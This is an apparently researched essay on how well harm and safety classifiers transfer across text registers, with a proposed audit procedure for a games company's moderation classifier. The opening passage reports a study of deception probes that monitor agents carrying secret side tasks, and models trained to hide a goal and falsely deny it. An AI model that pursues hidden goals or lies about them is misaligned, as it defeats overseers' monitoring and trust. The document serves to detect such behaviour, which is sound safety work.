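*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest transfer results so far. Its dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including chats, deception games and false reports about what a tool had returned. The transcripts are mostly artificial, and in nearly all of them a reader can tell from the text whether the model is lying. The team trained probes on these transcripts and tested them on logs of agents doing computer tasks. Some of the agents also had secret instructions to do something else.

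On the agent benchmarks SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best language models given the same logs without the agent's reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a false positive rate of 1%, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. Probes can therefore transfer from short artificial conversations to long logs full of commands, which must be a large change of register.

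The way the team asked the question probably helped. After each of the agent's actions, the program added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It then gave the model two possible replies, "Yes" and "No", and subtracted one reply's probe score from the other's. The probe read only this final exchange, which looked similar in training and testing, although the activations still reflected everything before it. If the register of the log raises both scores equally, the subtraction cancels the effect. Developers could try the same method with a classifier that reads only text, but its scores might depend less on whether the reply is true.

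Results kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset. Every smaller sample included all 28 families, so the improvement came from quantity rather than variety. The team used a more specific question for BashArena because the general questions caused too many false alarms in long logs. The secret instructions may have made misbehaviour easier to detect than if an agent had misbehaved without being told to.

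The probes also detected many lies that nobody could identify from the text. The team tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, comparing false denials of that goal with true denials of other goals. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. Comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" worked about as well on average.

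One of the eight models secretly promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to users whose system prompt marked them as enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers, at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users, so those denials would not be lies. Either way, a company that tested the model only as a free user would have caught almost none of the denials.

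## Building a predictor of transfer loss and testing it fairly

As of December 2026, no published study seems to use Biber's dimensions to predict a safety classifier's transfer loss. The support for the hypothesis is indirect. Chang and colleagues found that sentence structure helped predict accuracy on a sentence-inference task. Across Fan and colleagues' twelve collections, detectors trained on text closer in style to grooming chats tended to do better, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance.

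### The closest existing studies

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) tried to explain transfer with grammar, but they studied detectors of AI-written text rather than of harm. They took four kinds of human text (scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions) and had seven language models write a counterpart to each text. The detectors were nearly perfect on the kind of text they were trained on, but accuracy fell as low as 57% when a detector trained on abstracts was tested on news. They then correlated accuracy with shifts in 80 linguistic features, many of them similar to Biber's, such as pronouns, tenses and passives.

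For transfer between kinds of text, passives had the highest correlation, about 0.29. None of the 80 features remained significant once the team corrected for testing so many.

The way the team defined a shift weakens this evidence against register. For each feature, they took the gap between human and AI text in the training data and subtracted the same gap in the test data. Suppose the gap for passives is 3 in abstracts and 1 in news. The shift is then +2 from abstracts to news and −2 from news to abstracts. If accuracy is 60% in both directions, shift and accuracy don't correlate, even though a large shift went with low accuracy both times. The correlations therefore mostly reflect which direction of transfer is worse. Testing the hypothesis requires the absolute value of the shift.

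The study also shows how easily a search through many features can find a strong correlation that doesn't hold more broadly. For product reviews written by Llama, the best of the 80 features had a correlation above 0.7 with accuracy across different prompts. Across all models and kinds of text combined, the best feature's correlation was only 0.12.

In research on genre classification, the label is something close to register, and the topic changes between training and testing. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, trained classifiers to tell apart six genres, such as news reports, reviews and instructions, using texts that avoided a topic such as sport. They then tested the classifiers on texts about that topic. With 1,000 training texts per genre, one classifier's average F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.95 when the training texts covered the topic. In *Controlling Out-of-Domain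 Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2024), the larger GPT-4o also did worse, with its accuracy at choosing between two genres falling from 90% to 69% when the examples in its prompt avoided the test topic. A study of register therefore has to control for topic, since a change of topic alone can lower scores this much.

Repo's *Machine Learning in Modeling Historical Registers* (2026) also uses register as the label. Her classifiers of eighteenth-century texts transferred to a second corpus for letters and court cases but did poorly on hybrid registers. *Outliers, novel registers or plain errors?*, by Hellström, Henriksson and colleagues, proposes using Biber's dimensions to check whether web texts that get no register label are prediction errors. This is probably the closest anyone has come to using Biber's method to diagnose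 a classifier.

The most complete template for the missing study comes from medical imaging. In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) used six collections of heart ultrasound images. They trained programs to outline the left ventricle, measured how much worse each program did on the other collections, and predicted the drop from interpretable features such as texture and framing. Their predictor explained 61% of the variation in the drop for unseen target collections and 48% for unseen source collections. The most useful feature was the distance from a target image to its nearest neighbours in the source, which is close to coverage.

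Those percentages are probably optimistic. They are the best results from several models and feature sets, and they were computed over thousands of images from only six collections. A classifier could also tell the collections apart with about 97% accuracy even where the drop was small, so an easily detected difference doesn't necessarily cause a large drop.

### The study that would answer the question

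The study needs at least 20 labelled datasets, with several from each register. If only one dataset contains official letters, nobody can separate the effect of official prose from the peculiarities of that dataset.

The labels must mean the same thing in every dataset. The original annotators followed different rules, so it would be better to have one team relabel several hundred test items from each dataset under one written policy than just to merge the existing categories into "harmful" and "harmless". The researchers then train the same type of detector on each dataset, with equal numbers of texts and the same share of harmful ones, and test every detector on every dataset.

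Let *L*ᵢⱼ be the transfer loss from source *i* to target *j*. A regression then estimates how much each difference between the datasets adds to the loss:

*L*ᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁*D*ᵢⱼ + β₂*V*ᵢⱼ + β₃*T*ᵢⱼ + β₄*B*ᵢⱼ + β₅*N*ᵢⱼ + β₆*S*ᵢ + β₇*S*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

| Term | What it measures | What its coefficient means |
|---|---|---|
| *D*ᵢⱼ | Register distance | Extra loss per unit of register distance, for pairs alike in everything else; the hypothesis says it is positive |
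| *V*ᵢⱼ | Share of the target's vocabulary missing from the source | Loss associated with unfamiliar words |
| *T*ᵢⱼ | Distance between topics, from a topic model | Loss associated with a change of subject |
| *B*ᵢⱼ | Difference in the share of harmful items | How far the metric depends on class balance |
| *N*ᵢⱼ | Difference in the logarithm of text length | Loss associated with longer or shorter texts |
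| *S*ᵢ | The detector's performance on its own source | 0 if every point gained on the source carries over to the target, 1 if none does |
| *S*ⱼ | Performance on the target of a detector trained there | Negative if easier targets produce smaller losses |

The intercept β₀ is the expected loss when every term is zero, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the part of the loss that the regression doesn't explain. If β₁ were 0.04, a target at a register distance of 3 would lose 8 points more than an otherwise similar target at a distance of 1.

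Eight coefficients are a lot to estimate from 20 datasets, so the design should remove as many differences as it can. Using equal shares of harmful items makes *B* zero, and comparing texts of similar length does the same for *N*. Register itself makes some words unfamiliar, so including the vocabulary term *V* may hide part of register's effect, but leaving it out may attribute the effect of topic to register. The researchers should report β₁ with and without *V*.

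The regression also has to allow for losses that differ between the two directions of transfer. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023), a system for finding toxic words in comments kept 86% of its performance in one direction between two datasets and 56% in the other, apparently because of the toxicity classifier it relied on. The terms *S*ᵢ and *S*ⱼ can account for some of this difference. To capture the rest, the researchers could replace *D* with two terms, one for targets that are more involved than the source and one for targets that are less so.

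They should run the regression separately for recall, the false positive rate and AUROC. If detectors use register as a shortcut, β₁ should be large for recall and the false positive rate but small for AUROC.

Roussinov and Sharoff's design suggests a companion experiment within a single dataset. The researchers would train one detector on the texts with the lowest Dimension 1 scores and another on those with the highest, using equal numbers of harmful texts, and test both on other high-scoring texts. Because the annotators and the labelling rule are the same for all the texts, neither can explain a difference in the detectors' performance. The low- and high-scoring texts may still differ in topic, and only matched rewriting removes that difference.

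### Why 182 pairs are not 182 results

Bokaei and colleagues analysed 182 ordered pairs drawn from only 14 datasets, so each pair shares at least one dataset with 49 of the others. They calculated their *p*-value for language similarity, below one in a billion, as if the pairs were independent. If careless annotators labelled the Korean test set, all 13 detectors trained on other languages will do badly on it, and the analysis will count one problem 13 times. The correlation of about 0.7 that Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues found between word-frequency distance and performance drop in sentiment analysis calls for the same caution, because it is based on only five datasets.

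Political scientists have the same difficulty with pairs of countries. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, show that ordinary standard errors are far too small for such data. Their correction multiplies the regression's errors for every two pairs that share a member and adds the products to the variance. In simulations, it was reliable with about 50 to 100 units, but few studies of harm detection will have that many datasets.

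A permutation test is more practical. The usual version for tables of distances is the Mantel test, which Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, describe step by step. Adapted to transfer loss, it works like this:

1. Put the losses in one table and the register distances in another, with a row and a column for each dataset.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two tables.
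3. Shuffle the names of the datasets in the distance table, so that each dataset's whole row and column move together.
4. Recalculate the correlation, and repeat for thousands of shuffles or for every possible one.
5. The *p*-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, with a correlation at least as high as the original's.

The shuffle must move whole datasets, because shuffling individual pairs would break up the 13 bad results caused by one careless team of annotators.

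A regression with controls needs a more elaborate permutation test. Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders (2007), in *Sensitivity of MRQAP Tests to Collinearity and Autocorrelation Conditions*, introduced one called double semi-partialling. It first uses the controls to predict register distance, then shuffles only the part of the distance that the controls don't explain. It was one of the two most robust of the five methods the paper compared, though all five did badly when the data were extremely skewed and the predictors shared a strong common cause.

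Even these tests assume that the datasets are interchangeable before anyone looks at the losses. Guillot and Rousset simulated measurements that were unrelated to each other but had similar values at neighbouring sites. With 50 sites and the strongest similarity they tried, a test that should give 5% false positives gave 25% to 40%, and controlling for geographical distance didn't fix this. Datasets can also resemble each other. For example, the four that Bokaei and colleagues took from one compilation may share labelling habits as well as style. It is safest to treat such a group as a single dataset.

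### A correlation of 0.98 that fails

Suppose a team has five datasets. In this invented table, each cell gives the register distance, then the loss of recall in percentage points, averaged over both directions of transfer.

| | Tweets | Game chat | News-site comments | Official letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | 0.6 / 5 | 0.8 / 6 | 1.0 / 4 | 3.0 / 31 |
| Tweets | | 0.6 / 4 | 1.0 / 6 | 3.2 / 29 |
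| Game chat | | | 1.2 / 5 | 3.4 / 30 |
| News-site comments | | | | 2.8 / 30 |

The correlation between distance and loss over the ten pairs is 0.98. A standard test that treats the pairs as independent gives a *p*-value of about one in a million.

The permutation test gives much weaker evidence. There are 120 ways to assign the five dataset names. In the 24 that keep the letters dataset in its own place, the correlation is 0.97 or 0.98 however the other four are arranged. In the other 96, it is negative. Thirteen of the 120 arrangements reach at least the original correlation, so the *p*-value is 13/120, or 0.11.

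In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the team removes every pair that involves one dataset, fits the predictor to the rest, and predicts the missing losses. Without the letters, six pairs remain, all with short distances and small losses. The best straight line through them predicts a loss of 6 to 7 points for transfer to and from the letters, but the actual loss is 29 to 31 points.

If the team leaves out the forum comments instead, its predictions are off by only about 2 to 3 points, because the data still include the letters, where a large distance comes with a large loss. The correlation of 0.98 therefore depends on a single difference, the one between the letters and the other texts. The letters' formal grammar may explain that difference, but so may veiled threats or stricter annotators. The classifier might lose 30 points or 5 on a set of news articles at a distance of 3, and the team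 can't determine which from these data.

The test on the letters is the relevant one for the games company, which wants a forecast for incident reports because they are unlike any text it has labelled.

### Baselines

A register predictor is useful only if it makes smaller errors on held-out datasets than simpler methods do. There are four to beat.

The simplest baseline, the mean loss, ignores the target and predicts the average of the losses already observed. In the example, it predicts a loss of 5 points for the letters. The register predictor's error is less than 2 points smaller, and both predictions are badly wrong.

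Vocabulary overlap needs no grammatical tagger and did reasonably well for Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues. The researchers should calculate it both with and without function words, because the frequencies of pronouns and prepositions are already a crude register profile. If a predictor beats only the version without function words, its advantage may not come from Biber's dimensions.

Embedding distance compares the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent each text. These numbers reflect topic, meaning and style together, so embedding distance may predict transfer loss better than register features do, but it doesn't help anyone work out what has changed.

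The detector's own confidence is likely to be the hardest baseline to beat. Garg and colleagues proved that no method works without assumptions, but they also proposed a simple one that often works. Suppose the detector classifies 93% of forum comments correctly. The company finds the confidence level that 93% of those comments exceed. If only 80% of voice-chat turns exceed the same level, the predicted accuracy on voice chat is 80%. The company should use the detector's numerical scores for this rather than ask a language model how sure it is. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), 37% of language models' ratings of their own confidence were 10 out of 10, which leaves little room to distinguish easy texts from hard ones.

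The fairest test compares a predictor that uses only confidence with one that also uses register distance. Register could help even if it predicts transfer loss less well than confidence does, because it might reveal the shortcuts that make a detector confidently wrong.

The researchers should choose the metric, the datasets and the form of the predictor before they see any losses. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022) examined methods for predicting which trained model will work best on a new dataset. According to *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026), that study covered 715,000 experimental variations and found that even small changes in the set-up altered which method looked best. The target dataset and the evaluation metric mattered most.

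### What register could add

Even if register predicts losses no better than confidence does, it could still be worth measuring because it describes the features of the missing text. If confidence drops on incident reports, the company knows only to expect trouble with them. A register profile might show that the harmful forum comments are full of "you" and contractions, while the reports are full of passives and long noun phrases. The company would then know to collect threats written in the third person and in official prose.

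There is some evidence that this kind of knowledge helps, though the evidence is about topic rather than register. Roussinov and Sharoff generated artificial training texts on the topic their genre classifiers had never seen, and F1 rose by 2 to 6 points on average. Adding artificial texts without controlling the topic made no noticeable difference.

If a detector is a language model with a prompt, instructions in the prompt may be enough, without new training texts. Roussinov and colleagues told GPT-4o which features of style to consider and which topics to ignore. With examples that avoided the test topic, its accuracy at spotting AI-written text rose from 65% to 85%. Its accuracy at classifying genre rose less, from 69% to 76%. The company could similarly tell a detector to judge threats regardless of how formal they are, but nobody seems to have tested whether this works.

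### Identical texts, different policies

No measure of the text can predict every loss, because recall also depends on which texts are labelled harmful. Suppose two games studios use the same detector, which has a recall of 0.80 on its source, and receive the same 1,000 incident reports. In 60 reports the writer threatens somebody, and in another 140 the writer neutrally quotes an insult. The detector flags 50 of the threats and 20 of the quotations. If the first studio counts only the threats as harmful, the detector's recall there is 50/60, or 0.83. If the second studio also counts the quoted insults, recall there is 70/200, or 0.35.

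| | Studio A | Studio B |
|---|---|---|
| Is a quoted insult harmful? | No | Yes |
| Harmful reports | 60 | 200 |
| Harmful reports flagged | 50 | 70 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Transfer loss | −0.03 | 0.45 |

The reports have the same register profile, vocabulary, topics and embeddings at both studios, and the detector gives them the same scores. Any predictor based on these must therefore make the same forecast for both. The best compromise is to forecast a loss of 0.21, which is wrong by 0.24 for each studio. Reducing that error requires the written policy or some labelled reports, so more data or a better distance measure won't help.

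Something similar happens with real datasets. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity caught 94% of the abusive tweets in one dataset, but only 26% of the sexist tweets and 35% of the racist tweets in another. All of these were tweets, so register probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The datasets defined abuse differently, and sexist remarks can be polite.

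Differences in labeling policy can also distort the regression. If they are unrelated to register, they only add noise. But if the people who label formal documents tend to have stricter rules, β₁ will be positive even if detectors handle formal grammar perfectly. This is the main reason to relabel the test sets under one policy.

### Results that would settle it

The hypothesis would be well supported if β₁ were positive in a permutation test of whole datasets, with the controls included, and if adding register distance to the detector's confidence reduced the error on held-out datasets. The result should hold for several detectors and shouldn't depend on one unusual dataset, as it did with the letters. Matched rewriting should then show the same detectors making more mistakes when only the register changes. Without that check, the regression could reflect something that tends to accompany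 register, such as how openly people express harm.

A β₁ close to zero would be evidence against the hypothesis if the margin of error were narrow enough to rule out an effect of, say, one point of recall per unit of distance. The datasets would also have to range from conversation to official documents, since a study of only social-media posts could easily miss a real effect. If β₁ were clearly positive for small detectors but near zero for the largest, the hypothesis would hold for older systems but be of little use for new ones.

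With 14 datasets, the most likely outcome is a margin of error too wide to support either conclusion. It is also quite possible that register will predict false alarms but not missed harm, because unlabelled text shows the profile of the harmless majority much better than that of the harmful minority. The company could still use such a predictor to estimate how many harmless voice-chat turns its moderators will have to review, but not how many threats the classifier will miss.

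## Auditing a monitor before a new deployment

No published study has tested a complete register audit, so the procedure here is a proposal based on separate experiments. The games company follows it before using its forum-comment classifier on voice-chat transcripts and on incident reports. All of the company's figures are invented.

1. Profile the source and each target.
2. Mark the parts of each target that the training text barely covers.
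3. Label a sample, stratified by register and detector score.
4. Run matched rewrites for the riskiest parts.
5. Reset the thresholds.
6. Decide whether to deploy, restrict, retrain or refuse.
7. Set triggers for a repeat audit.

Before the audit starts, the company writes down its labelling policy and the results it would accept. Under this policy, a reporter who quotes an insult has not written anything harmful. A tool that picks items for moderators to read must catch at least 70% of harmful items and flag at most 5% of harmless ones. At least 90% of automatic mutes must be correct.

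### Profiles and gaps

The company randomly samples 2,000 training comments, 2,000 voice-chat turns and 2,000 incident reports. It excludes pasted chat logs from the reports' profiles. Single turns are too short to score reliably, so each turn gets the scores of the 200 words of conversation around it. Each comment likewise gets the scores of the 200 words around it in its thread.

| | Involvement | Density | Distance from forum | Coverage |
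|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | 2 | 0 | | 99% |
| Voice chat | 12 | −4 | 1.12 | 95% |
| Incident reports | −18 | 8 | 2.24 | 73% |

Coverage here is the share of texts that fall within the distance that contains 99% of forum comments. Two random halves of the forum sample are only 0.06 apart, so neither target's distance is due to chance.

The 27% of reports outside that distance sound the most official and come from staff and from players with a formal complaint. The company calls these formal reports and the rest plain reports. Harmful forum comments are also more involved than harmless ones, so the company expects extra false alarms in voice chat and missed harm in reports, especially formal ones. These are guesses about where to focus labeling. Voice chat needs labels too, because nobody has shown that a small register distance makes a detector safe to use.

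### How many labels

If a sample contains *n* harmful items and the detector's recall is *R*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*R*(1 − *R*)/*n*). For a recall of 0.8 and a margin of 5 percentage points,

*n* = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

If 1% of voice-chat turns are harmful, a random sample needs about 24,600 turns to contain 246 harmful ones. If 10% of incident reports are harmful, the sample needs about 2,460 reports. Widening the margin of error from 5 points to 10 cuts each sample to a quarter of its size.

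Published evaluations often have fewer harmful items than this. The detector in *Anti-AI in the Wild* missed 24 of the 112 toxic posts in a set of 766 human-labelled posts, a recall of 0.79. If those 112 were a random sample of toxic posts, the margin of error would be nearly 8 percentage points either way.

The company could save money by labelling only the items the classifier flags, but this would measure precision and not recall, which also depends on the harmful items the classifier didn't flag. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) found a fairly high rate of toxic messages in live-stream chat that had already been moderated.

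Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) give another example of high accuracy with low recall in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. Their keyword filter for comments on news sites classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean precision and recall.

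Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed. The company divides the traffic into groups, labels a random sample from each, and scales up each result by the size of its group. The estimate stays unbiased even if the grouping is poor, because people still decide every label. Wei and colleagues grouped the unfiltered comments by a language model's toxicity scores and needed up to half as many labels as with random sampling. On six Reddit forums, they saved an estimated 15% to 42% of labels, although they had trained the scoring model on a seventh forum.

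### Labelling the voice chat

The company uses a second model to look for suspicious turns among those its classifier passed. The company expects the three groups in the table below to hold about 800, 165 and 35 harmful turns per 100,000. With the most efficient split of labels among the groups, a margin of error of 5 points would take about 9,800 labels, compared with 24,600 if turns were sampled at random. The company settles for a margin of 10 points and pays for 2,450 labels.

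| Group | Turns per 100,000 | Labelled | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,700 | 550 | 41 | 798 |
| Unflagged, second model suspicious | 3,300 | 550 | 28 | 168 |
| Unflagged, all others | 86,000 | 1,350 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 798/966, or 0.83. The false positive rate is 10%, double the rate on the forum.

The last row shows that the planned margin was optimistic. When a random sample of *n* items contains no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.22%, or 191 more missed turns per 100,000, which would lower recall to 0.69. The formula for the margin assumes bell-shaped errors and is unreliable when a group yields only one or two harmful items. If the company had skipped this group, it would have reported a recall of 0.83 without knowing about this risk.

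The 5% of voice chat outside the forum's range probably contains about 50 harmful turns per 100,000. Finding enough of them to estimate recall separately would be too expensive, so the company reports one recall figure for all voice chat.

### Labelling the reports

The company has 10,000 recent reports. It labels all 332 that the classifier flagged and 600 unflagged reports of each kind.

| | Plain reports | Formal reports |
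|---|---|---|
| Total | 7,300 | 2,700 |
| Flagged | 294 | 38 |
| Harmful among the flagged | 270 | 30 |
| Harmful among 600 unflagged | 28 | 83 |
| Estimated harmful reports missed | 327 | 368 |
| Recall (95% range) | 0.45 (0.38 to 0.56) | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.09) |

Overall recall is 0.30, to within about 4 points, from 1,532 labels. A simple random sample would need about 3,400 for the same margin.

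Nearly all of that saving comes from separating flagged reports from unflagged ones. If the company had ignored register and drawn its 1,200 unflagged reports at random, the overall figure would have been almost as precise. But only about 330 of those reports would have been formal, and around 46 of the formal ones would have been harmful, instead of 83. Stratifying by register mainly helps by providing enough examples from a small register to judge it separately.

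Other sampling methods can further reduce the number of labels needed. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide items into groups and, within each group, favour items that the model seems likely to get wrong. They then give less weight to labels from items that had a higher chance of selection, which removes the bias. On credit default data, this was 1.42 times as efficient as random sampling, so it needed about 30% fewer labels. On images of handwritten digits, it was about nine times as efficient. On another set of digits, it was 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling, while the same method without groups was 3.4 times as efficient.

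None of their six datasets was text, and the method could work poorly if the classifier relies on register. If the classifier is confidently wrong about formal threats, the method will rarely select them, and the few it does select will have very large weights. The company should set a minimum chance of selection for every item. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes another way to choose which items to label, which can also be run separately within each group.

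### Estimating errors without labels

The company might hope to use a language model instead of people to find the classifier's errors. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests this idea for services where privacy rules stop anyone from reading users' messages. Its evaluators take a text and a guardrail's verdict and predict whether the verdict is right. The paper tests them on 13 safety and security datasets, holding out each in turn so that the evaluator has no labels from it.

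| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Best evaluator's accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 84% | 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 69% | 83% | 13.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 79% | 11.2 |

The gains are measured against assuming that every verdict is right. A verdict is either "harmful" or "harmless", so detecting a wrong verdict also identifies the correct one. The best evaluators all used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples, and their gains were large mostly because GPT-5.4 classified these texts better than the guardrails did. Gains were smaller for the more accurate guardrails. For Qwen3Guard, the best evaluator helped on only six of the 13 datasets.

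The evaluators were also poor at estimating overall accuracy. Among those that gave probabilities, even the best had an average gap of about 21 percentage points between its stated confidence and how often it was right. But for every guardrail and every evaluator that gave probabilities, the verdicts given the highest confidence were right more often than those given the lowest. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the evaluators to rank verdicts and decide which ones to hold back.

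The games company can use an evaluator as its second model, to pick out suspicious unflagged turns for people to label. The evaluator shouldn't replace the random sample of the other turns, because it may miss the same kinds of text as the classifier. The datasets covered harmful prompts, jailbreaks and similar attacks, so the results don't show how well an evaluator works when the register changes.

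### Rewrites and new thresholds

Formal reports are now the clearest risk. The company has writers turn 100 harmful forum comments into formal reports, and the classifier's recall falls from 0.80 to 0.30. Recall on real formal reports is lower still, at 0.08, so formal grammar explains much of the loss but not all of it. When the company reads the missed reports, it finds that many of the threats are also veiled. The writers also turn 100 harmless comments into voice-chat turns, and false alarms rise from 5 to 11, close to the 10% rate in real voice chat.

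Next, the company uses half of the labelled items to choose new thresholds, aiming for a false positive rate of 5% on each kind of text. It uses the other half to measure the results, because measuring them on the same items would make them look too good.

| | Old threshold | New threshold | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice chat | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 5% |
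| Plain reports | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 5% |
| Formal reports | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 5% |

The new threshold fixes the classifier's errors on plain reports, whose scores were mostly just too low. It doesn't fix the errors on formal reports, because the classifier is bad at ranking harmful ones above harmless ones. To catch 80% of the harmful formal reports, the company would have to flag about a third of the harmless ones.

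The company could reset a threshold using only harmless items, which are much easier to find than harmful ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this in cases where a developer updates a language model but keeps the old probe and threshold. They rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and moved the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of them. In all nine cases in their first set, the false positive rate on other prompts returned to within 2% of that target.

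This method doesn't control recall. In one case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The stored prompts also have to be harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts has only ten above it, and the harmful prompts took all ten places. About ten of every 1,000 voice-chat turns are also harmful. Most would score lower than those ten prompts, so recall would fall less, but the company should still have people check the reference set.

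### The decision

For plain reports, the company deploys the classifier at the new threshold. Recall and the false positive rate both meet its standard.

For voice chat, the company only lets the classifier suggest turns for moderators to review. It doesn't allow automatic mutes, and it keeps the button players use to report abuse. Estimated recall is 0.72, above the required 0.70, but it might be as low as 0.60 because the sample could not rule out more missed turns. Only about 12% of the flagged turns would be harmful, because harm is rare.

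The company will not use the current classifier on formal reports. Instead, people will read all of them, and the company will retrain the classifier on threats written in official prose. It can add the harmful formal reports from the audit to the training data, but it will then need new ones to test the retrained classifier.

Automatic mutes would need a stronger guarantee. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that act only on high-confidence items and leave the rest to people. It calculates how many labelled items a developer needs to certify, with 95% confidence for all groups together, that at least 90% of those actions are right.

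| Groups to certify | True error rate | Labels needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

These numbers give each group an 80% chance of passing. Certifying more groups moderately increases the number of labels needed, but an error rate close to the 10% limit increases it enormously. If the company found a high threshold at which 95% of flagged turns were harmful, it could probably certify automatic mutes with fewer than 200 labels. At 91%, it would need thousands. The certificate does not measure how much abuse the system misses.

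Splitting traffic into finer groups can also reduce how much of it a system may handle. For a classifier that blocked comments on news sites, certificates at the 90% target covered 97% of traffic when it was treated as one group and 85% when it was split into five. An auditor who wants a guarantee for each register should therefore define a few broad registers.

### When to repeat the audit

A model update can make an audit out of date even if the text stays the same. Shire and Kim examined 18 combinations of a model update and a dataset, with each probe's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the first nine, most of which replaced a basic text predictor with its assistant version, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight cases. In the other nine, which were updates to assistant models, it at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. The second set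 is closer to what most companies would do, so a failure rate of about a third may be more realistic. The models were small, though, with nine billion parameters or fewer.

In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Another update cut recall from 0.738 to 0.365 and lowered the AUROC by 0.0043. Staleness tests based on AUROC flagged none of the 18 cases. Shire and Kim got much better results from a simple check of whether the share of stored harmless prompts above the threshold had doubled or halved. It caught about 94% of the damaging changes at various layers of the models and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others.

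The company's classifier reads text, so it doesn't depend on another model's activations. But its voice-chat input comes from speech-recognition software, and an update to that software could shift the scores in a similar way. The company therefore stores 1,000 harmless recordings as well as their transcripts.

Changes in meaning are harder to catch. Priye and colleagues simulated one by turning some of a system's correct, high-confidence answers into errors without changing the inputs. When the shift affected 2.5% of outcomes, their monitoring caught it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A register profile would never have caught it, because it measures only the inputs.

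Small monthly samples won't be enough to detect a moderate fall in recall. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 0.80 to 0.70, the company would need about 290 harmful items both before and after it. It uses cheaper warning signs and repeats the audit if any of these happens:

- The share of formal reports rises from 27% to more than 35%, or the distance between this month's voice chat and the audited sample exceeds 0.3.
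- After a software update, the classifier flags twice or half as many of the stored harmless items as before.
- After an update, it catches at least 10 fewer of 100 stored harmful items.
- The company changes its labelling policy.
- Six months pass.

### How the audit can go wrong

Errors in transcripts and grammatical tags can create a register difference or hide one. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports that speech recognition typically gets 8% to 12% of words wrong in noisy conditions. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), speech recognition software correctly transcribed only 30% to 56% of disfluencies, such as repeated or interrupted words. A transcript can therefore resemble edited writing more closely than the original conversation did.

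Taggers add their own errors. The tagger that Le Foll and Shakir tested performed worst on text messages and social media posts. Vine (2011), in *High Frequency Multifunctional Words*, found rather high error rates for "as", "like" and "so", which are all common in conversation.

Messages that mix languages are harder still. In *PERCEPT* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash tagged English words in Persian posts with 97% accuracy, but its macro-F1 was only 77%, so it did much worse on some less common word classes. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025) reports that language models often struggle to tag mixed Hindi and English. Even finding the mixed messages is difficult. *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats* (2025) compared two standard language-identification tools with a language model and found low agreement (kappa about 0.25). The tools labelled "lemme", as in "lemme try", as Slovenian and Italian.

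The company can check for these problems by tagging a few transcripts by hand and rerunning the profiles with a second tagger. If the distance changes a lot, or drops when the company removes mixed-language messages, it is partly an artefact.

A classifier can also fail on a small register with little effect on its overall recall. If lawyers' letters make up 2% of harmful reports and the classifier misses every one, overall recall falls by less than 2 points. To find such failures, the company can read the 50 reports farthest from the forum comments and look for recognisable kinds of text that the classifier never flags.

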